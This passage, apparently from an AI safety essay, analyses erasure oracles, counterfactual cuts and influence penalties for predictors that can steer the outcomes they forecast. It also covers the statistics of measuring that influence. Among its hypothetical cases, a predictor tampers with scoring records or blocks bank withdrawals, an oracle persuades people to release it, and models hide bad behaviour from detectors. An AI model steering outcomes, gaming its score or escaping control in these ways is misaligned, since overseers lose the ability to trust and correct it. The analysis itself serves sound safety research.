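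The researchers who introduced control incentives agreed that removing such an incentive doesn't protect a variable from influence, especially when the variable is statistically related to the score. They renamed the concept the "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from side effects. Armstrong replied that the problem was worse than an ordinary side effect, because the algorithm could learn to act as if it were trying to manipulate the player's opinion.

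Farquhar and colleagues later called such cases "incentivized side-effects" and left them for future work. They suggest looking for these cases by measuring how much information the delicate variable and the score share. They also warn that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into the separate variables of a causal diagram.

Holtman, who designed the imaginary erasures in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, analyzed the game differently. He added an arrow from skill to opinion and kept a direct arrow from the choice of opponent to spending, because the choice can affect spending in other ways. For example, an opponent might steal all of a player's possessions, forcing the player to buy replacements. In his view, the cut removes the algorithm's incentive to control opinions, as the diagram indicates, but not its incentive to raise spending or its ability to change opinions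 in the process.

Holtman's remedy is to restore the player's original skill as well as the original opinion, so the algorithm no longer has to predict the spending of someone who has learned to use the mace but hasn't changed their opinion. The designer can keep blocking further routes of influence as they turn up, but each one blocked makes the algorithm worse at raising spending. Holtman notes that a designer who wants to go that far could more simply choose opponents at random.

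He also gives an example in which the cut works well. A site shows a reader up to five posts in a row, stopping when the reader doesn't click. The reader has a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post. The chance is only 40% for the first panda post, but a reader who clicks on it is then certain to click on the rest. Five panda posts therefore get an average of 2 clicks, compared with 0.97 for five cat posts. If the site scores the posts as if the reader's opinion of pandas never changed, the predicted total for pandas is only 0.66, so the site shows cat posts.

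The cut works better on a forecaster than on the game's algorithm, because it can replace the whole outcome instead of one influence on it. But the replacement can still let some influence through. Suppose the designer uses the bank's recent withdrawals to estimate the chance of a run without a report, but those withdrawals already reflect the report. If a quarter of the report's influence gets into the estimate, the predictor is scored as if the chance were 0.3 + 0.1(p − 0.3). Its best report is then 0.275 instead of 0.3, so the designer's mistake gives it a small incentive to steer.

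Real erasures avoid this problem because they show what happens when nobody reads the report. Armstrong and Gorman say their objection doesn't apply to a counterfactual based on a random future event that the system can't affect. Erasures that happen only in a planning model don't avoid the problem, because the model still has to predict the unread outcome correctly.

### When other forecasts stay public

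Withholding one forecast doesn't leave the public without a forecast if other predictors still publish theirs. The company makes a profit of 6 if nobody sees a forecast and 4.2 + 0.6p if people see a forecast of p. Suppose two firms each train an erasure oracle to predict the company's profit, and each independently withholds its forecast one time in a hundred. When the first firm withholds its forecast, the public almost always reads the second firm's.

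Each oracle therefore learns about a world shaped by the other's forecasts. If both settle on the same forecast, it satisfies

p = 0.99(4.2 + 0.6p) + 0.01 × 6,

which gives about 10.4. That is close to the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5 and far from the 6 that each firm wanted. Neither oracle gains by steering, because its own forecast is hidden whenever it receives a score. But where several forecasts would fulfill themselves, as in the bank with a 10% or 90% chance of failing, the two oracles could settle on the worse one.

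If five firms each withhold a tenth of their forecasts independently, all five forecasts are hidden together only once in 100,000 occasions. The firms can fix this by withholding their forecasts at the same times, but every influential forecaster has to cooperate.

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure because of a similar problem. Suppose each oracle has a one-in-ten chance of being erased, and people consult the second whenever the first is erased. The second predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. The first oracle's best answer is then 0.9 × 7.8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.62. With only one backup, the answers still depend on what happens when nobody reads a forecast, but each further backup moves the first oracle's answer closer to 10.5.

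### What erasure doesn't block

Erasure stops the answer from affecting the outcome, but the system's other actions can still affect it. Suppose the newspaper's predictor also has access to the bank's payment system. Even if its report is erased, it can report 0 and block withdrawals until the week is over. With no run, its loss is 0, compared with an expected loss of 0.21 for an honest report. It could also get a loss of 0 by tampering with the program that records runs.

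If the predictor had access to the payment system, the two-world diagram from *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* would need an arrow from the predictor to the world where nobody reads the answer, and the predictor would again have an incentive to steer the outcome in that world. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by assuming that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers.

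Designers can reduce the risk by shutting the predictor down as soon as it answers, even after an erasure, and having a separate program calculate the score. Critics of erasure point out that the predictor must still run for some time before it answers. They also doubt that designers can build a scoring program that a far more intelligent system couldn't manipulate.

Another objection is that early in training, when an oracle may try answers almost at random, one of its answers could by chance persuade people to release it. People read most of these untested answers because the oracle receives scores only on the rare erased occasions. Defenders reply that a random message is extremely unlikely to persuade people to do this, and that nothing in the training makes it more likely.

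Some critics also worry that a system might care about later copies of itself. The current copy gains nothing from a persuasive message, but the message could help a later copy get a perfect score. Erasure doesn't remove this motive. The designer has to train a system that values only its current score, and there is no simple test for whether a system does.

Finally, the erasures have to be unpredictable. Otherwise the system could save its good answers for the occasions when it is scored, and the designer couldn't use its scores to judge the answers that people read. Choosing the erasures at random, after the system has answered, prevents this.

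### Which failures need a motive

One way to separate these failures is to ask whether they would still happen if the predictor gained nothing from them:

| Failure | If the predictor gains nothing | If the predictor gains |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed effects | Some influence goes unmeasured by accident | It favors influence that arrives after the measurement |
| Offsetting | It would rarely cancel its own effects except by chance | It cancels them when this reduces the penalty |
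| Helpers | Other systems may react to its forecasts | It favors forecasts that lead others to act for it |
| A path missing from the cut | The forecast may have side effects | It steers along any missing path that reaches its score |
| Several erasure oracles | They learn from one another's public forecasts | No further gain while each is scored only on its own hidden forecasts |
| Other actions during scoring | Accidents are possible | It changes the outcome or the record to match its answer |

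The game falls between the two kinds of failure. The algorithm's objective is to raise spending, not to change opinions. But a statistical mistake makes changing opinions look like a profitable strategy, so the algorithm manipulates them to raise spending.

Greater capability might fix one of these failures but would worsen the other. With a better model of players, a predictor might separate skill from opinion, which would make the cut work. A better model of depositors would help a penalized predictor find ways to influence them that the designer doesn't measure. Researchers have similarly found that language models sometimes learn to hide bad behavior when training penalizes only what a detector catches.

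The cut leaves a predictor fewer ways around the safeguard than a penalty does. Under a penalty, the real outcome still determines the predictive loss, so the predictor can lower that loss by making the outcome more predictable in any way the penalty doesn't measure. Under the cut, it has to change the substitute outcome or how the designer estimates it. That is hard for a system that can only publish forecasts if the substitute comes from real erasures, but a substitute that comes from a causal model is only as safe as the model.

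## What has to be estimated, and from what data

With real erasures, a designer needs only the outcomes of forecasts that nobody read. In the newspaper example, the designer records how often banks suffer runs when an erasure hides the report. A modelled cut lets people read every report, so the designer has to estimate what would have happened to the same banks if nobody had read the reports.

An influence penalty requires more data, because the designer must know the chance of a run both with and without the report, for every report the predictor might make. At the original bank, erasures only have to supply the number 0.3, while the penalty requires the whole line 0.18 + 0.4p, including its values for reports the newspaper has never published.

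### Two outcomes for the same bank

Suppose researchers publish a reassuring report about a random half of a large group of banks and publish nothing about the rest. The two halves are alike on average, so the difference between their rates of bank runs measures the report's influence. Because each bank is in only one half, the experiment shows how common runs are with and without the report, but not both outcomes for any one bank.

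Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, constructed two models that show how much this leaves open. Applied to banks, each model has three equally common kinds of bank:

| Kind of bank | Model in which every outcome changes | Model in which one outcome in three changes |
|---|---|---|
| A | No run without the report, a run with it | A run either way |
| B | A run without the report, no run with it | A run without the report, no run with it |
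| C | A run without the report, no run with it | No run either way |

In both models, two thirds of banks suffer a run without the report and one third do with it. Every possible experiment gives the same results in both models, although the report changes three times as many outcomes in one as in the other.

A penalty on the distance between distributions compares only the two rates, so it is the same in both models. A per-case penalty depends on the number of banks whose outcomes changed, which no experiment can measure. Carey defines the impact incentive with a per-case distance, but suggests that designers avoid the measurement problem by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

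Experiments do put limits on the per-case number. In the original bank run, a report of 0 lowers the chance of a run from 0.3 to 0.18, so it changes the outcome for at least 12% of banks and at most 48%. The maximum occurs if every bank that would have had a run avoids it and a different 18% have one instead. The honest report of 0.3 leaves the overall rate unchanged but could change the outcome for between 0% and 60% of banks. A designer using a per-case penalty therefore can't rule out that the honest report should get the larger penalty.

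When a report starts some runs and prevents others, comparing distributions within groups of similar banks captures more of its influence. Suppose a report of 0 lowers the chance of a run from 0.5 to 0.2 at large banks, which are half the total, and raises it from 0.1 to 0.16 at small ones. The overall chance falls from 0.3 to 0.18, an influence of 0.12. Averaging the sizes of the influence in the two groups, 0.3 and 0.06, gives 0.18 instead, because the increase at small banks no longer cancels part of the decrease at large ones.

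### Blocking only part of an effect

The plain counterfactual cut requires only the chance of a run at banks like this one when nobody reads the report. It doesn't require knowing what would happen to the same bank both with and without the report being read. Path-specific objectives can require more, because they count some of a forecast's effects and block others.

Avin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example in which AZT, a drug for AIDS patients, can cause pneumonia. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. To find out how AZT would affect survival if it didn't change the use of antibiotics, we have to imagine patients who take AZT but get the antibiotics they would have got without it. We then have to use two values for the same patient's pneumonia, its severity with AZT to work out its direct effect on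 survival and its severity without AZT to work out the antibiotics.

They call a variable like this a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. They proved that experiments can't determine a path-specific effect if the action affects a variable along a permitted path, and that variable then affects the result along both a permitted path and a blocked one. If there is no such variable and there are no hidden common causes, experiments are enough. In the same example, AZT also causes headaches, which affect survival only through painkillers, so experiments can isolate the effect of the painkillers.

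The uncertainty can be large. In another of their examples, two models agree on every experiment, but when one path is blocked, an event is certain in one and has a probability of 5/6 in the other.

The newspaper faces this problem if its forecasts have effects over several days. Suppose Monday's forecast leads a bank to raise cash. On Tuesday, the cash helps the bank pay withdrawals and reassures depositors. The designer wants the score to include the first effect but not the second. The calculation then requires both the cash the bank raised after the forecast and the cash it would have held without a forecast. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, experiments can't determine their path-specific effects beyond a single time step.

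One solution is to block more arrows. Avin and colleagues showed that every path-specific effect that experiments can determine is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the action. The newspaper's designer could therefore score forecasts as if they never led the bank to raise cash, but this would also remove the effect the designer wanted to keep. The plain cut blocks only the arrow from the report to the run, so real erasures can supply the data needed to estimate it.

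*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes the same limit in a diagram with four paths, two of which pass through a variable called a recanting witness. Under standard assumptions, researchers can estimate the total effect through that variable, but not the separate effect along each of the two paths.

Stronger assumptions can fill the gap. Avin and colleagues note that experiments are enough in linear models, where effects add up. Other methods assume that certain variables are independent across worlds that could never both happen. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) explains this assumption for an effect along a single path. Carey points out that no experiment could test assumptions that connect two such worlds.

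A simulation avoids the problem because it can run the same case twice with the same chance events, once with the forecast and once without it. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this, and Carroll and colleagues did something similar for users' tastes. But the estimate then applies to the simulation, and its designers still have to show that real depositors behave the same way.

Designers may not be able to get the answer from the predictor's own knowledge of the world either. Carey cites a proof that a system must learn some causal structure to perform well across a wide enough range of changes to its environment, but the proof covers only the results of interventions, not both outcomes for the same case. Carey adds that a system's knowledge may be spread across millions of weights, where designers can't easily read it.

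### How many forecasts it takes

Even influence that experiments can measure takes a lot of data. Suppose the newspaper makes 10,000 forecasts and erases a tenth of them, and runs happen about 30% of the time whether or not people read the forecast. The standard error of the measured influence, which is the typical size of its random error, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 9,000) ≈ 0.015.

An influence of 0.04 is therefore barely detectable. If the newspaper measures 0.04, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.07. A standard test will miss a true influence of 0.04 about a quarter of the time.

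Most of this error comes from the small number of erased forecasts. Publishing 90,000 forecasts instead of 9,000 would hardly reduce it. Erasing half of the original 10,000 would lower the standard error to about 0.009, but the newspaper would have to withhold 5,000 forecasts instead of 1,000.

These figures are for the average influence of all the newspaper's reports, but a penalty requires measuring the influence of each report separately. If the reports fall evenly into ten levels, each level has 100 erased forecasts and 900 published ones, and the standard error rises to 0.048. With an absolute penalty, random errors in either direction count as influence, so a report with no influence would appear to have an influence of about 0.04 on average.

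Under the cut, the predictor also has to learn from only 100 erased outcomes at each level, with a standard error of about 0.046. That is tolerable in a forecast of 0.3, but it is larger than the influence the penalty is meant to measure.

Withholding a useful forecast can do harm. In the flood example, each time an erasure hides an accurate warning, about 200 more of the town's 1,000 houses suffer damage. Because one flood hits all the houses together, ten erased warnings give the designer closer to ten observations than 10,000.

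Rare events are even harder to estimate. If an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, 1,000 erased forecasts will include one such event on average, and more than a third of the time they will include none. For a one-off event, such as a particular election, the newspaper can either publish its forecast or withhold it, so it will see the result of only one of those choices. The designer then has to decide which past elections are similar enough to learn from.

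### Looking for influence in old forecasts

A newspaper that can't withhold forecasts might try to estimate their influence from its archives. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues studied when this can work. Their method trains a second model on past cases, using the facts about each case and the prediction people received. The second model estimates what would have happened if people had received a different prediction.

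A predictor's influence is hard to estimate mainly because most predictors always give the same prediction for the same facts. Let b be the chance of a run if nobody reads the report, and suppose the chance becomes 0.6b + 0.4p if people read a report of p. This formula covers both the original bank and the shakier one. An honest predictor always reports p = b, so the chance of a run stays at b. Its archive would look the same if its reports had no influence or if they completely determined the outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no amount of data from such a predictor can reveal its influence.

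They found three situations in which past data can be enough:

- **The predictions include some randomness.** For example, a company may add noise to protect people's privacy. Similar cases then receive different predictions, and researchers can compare their outcomes.
- **The predictor is more complicated than the process it predicts.** Suppose bad loans raise the chance of a run in a straight line, but the predictor's reports follow a curve. Any matching curve in the outcomes must come from the reports.
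- **The predictions fall into categories.** If the newspaper labels banks only "safe" or "risky", researchers can compare banks just on either side of the dividing line.

Only the first works without assumptions about the form of the influence. The other two assume that the effects of the facts and the prediction add together. Without that assumption, comparing banks near the dividing line shows the influence only for those banks.

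In tests with real census data and simulated influence, when the old predictor was a simple linear function of the facts, the second model did worse with the old predictions as an input than without them, because it attributed everything to them. Adding noise, making the old predictor more complicated, or rounding its predictions each solved the problem, and with 200,000 examples a little noise was enough.

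With 5,000 examples, the errors grew as the new predictions moved further from the old ones. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend changing a predictor gradually. These errors are a problem for an influence penalty, which also requires measuring the influence of extreme reports that an honest predictor would rarely have made.

The method also needs a record of the predictions people received, which few public datasets include. It assumes that a prediction about one case doesn't affect the outcome of another, so it could give the wrong answer if a bad prediction about one bank frightens another bank's depositors.

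### Testing with random predictions

Designers can also create the randomness on purpose. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test for influence that designers can run before they train or release a predictor. They assign each case a prediction of "yes" or "no" at random and, once the outcomes are known, use a standard statistical test to check whether they differ between the two groups.

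If a is the chance of the event after a "no" and c is the chance after a "yes", they estimate that each group needs

N = 3.841 × [2(a + c) − (a + c)²] / [2(a − c)²]

cases, where 3.841 is the cutoff for significance at the 5% level. For chances of 0.30 and 0.34, this gives about 1,045 cases per group. That is really a minimum, because at that size the test would detect the influence only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection would take about twice as many cases. If a prediction doubles the chance of a rare event from 0.001 to 0.002, the same formula gives about 11,500 cases per group.

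In simulations, ten cases per group were enough to detect very large effects, but 10,000 were not enough when the two chances were nearly equal. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that can't be reliably detected with a given number of cases. They also simulated influence in real datasets on subjects such as loans and breast cancer. Detection was harder when one outcome was much more common than the other.

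They found no dataset made for studying this kind of influence, so they used records from a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items at random positions on the page. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect in the men's data but not in the women's. Only about one recommendation in 2,000 led to a click, and the test detected the effect in 52% of random samples of 100,000 from the men's data. These results help show how much data is needed to detect a small effect, but they aren't evidence that forecasts influence shoppers, because an item's position isn't a forecast.

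The test compares averages, so it can miss influence that helps some people and harms others. A negative result therefore doesn't prove that a predictor has no influence. The size of the penalty depends on the influence of each possible report, so a positive result doesn't directly determine it.

Random predictions can also do more harm than making no prediction. The newspaper would have to tell depositors that some sound banks were about to fail, and a hospital might have to base treatment on a random forecast of death. Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that if influence is hard to detect and testing is too costly or unethical, it may be wrong to use a predictor unless researchers can measure its influence another way.

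A trial in one place may also mislead designers about the rest of the population. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues consider a German employment service that tests a predictor in Bavaria before using it nationwide. People with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment get job training, which may help them find work. In the worst case, the predictions come true in the trial, but people's reactions make them false in the rest of the country.

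Rodemann and colleagues proved limits on how far a predictor's accuracy in a trial can differ from its accuracy in the whole population. When they applied one of these limits to German employment records, it became looser as the employment service assigned more people to training. The more a predictor changes what happens to people, the weaker the guarantee about its accuracy outside the trial. The guarantee covers the worst case, so actual errors may be much smaller.

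### What an estimation error does

Suppose the designer estimates that the chance of a run is 0.27 if nobody reads the forecast, when the true chance is 0.3. With 1,000 erased forecasts, an error this large would be unlikely but not extraordinary.

| Scoring | Best report | Chance of a run once people read it |
|---|---|---|
| Either remedy, correct baseline of 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cut, mistaken baseline of 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.288 |
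| Absolute penalty with λ = 0.5, mistaken baseline of 0.27 | 0.225 | 0.27 |

With the cut, the error makes the target wrong, so the predictor reports 0.27. It still has no incentive to change the outcome, because nothing it publishes can change the designer's estimate. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that all their ways of approximating a default remove the control incentive, even when the estimate is inaccurate.

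With the penalty, the same error gives the predictor an incentive to move the chance of a run to 0.27. Its report is further from the truth and changes the outcome more than under the cut.

A designer can also know the baseline but mismeasure the size of the influence, which makes the penalty the wrong size. If the designer underestimates the influence, the predictor can start steering again, as it did in the original bank run when the designer measured only half of its influence.

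Overestimating influence can also do harm. In the flood example, a squared penalty with a weight of 0.5 leads to the accurate report of 0.4. If the designer overestimates the influence by a factor of two, the penalty becomes four times as large and the best report falls to 0.34. The flood then damages about 30 more houses in a town of 1,000.

A predictor that compares many possible reports will also tend to choose ones whose influence the designer has underestimated. Suppose ten wordings of a forecast each have a true influence of 0.1, and the designer measures each one separately with a standard error of 0.048. On average, the lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.026. If the wordings are otherwise equally good, the predictor will choose that one and get only about a quarter of the penalty it should. Under the cut, the predictor gains nothing by choosing a different wording, because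 the estimated outcome without a forecast is the same for all ten.
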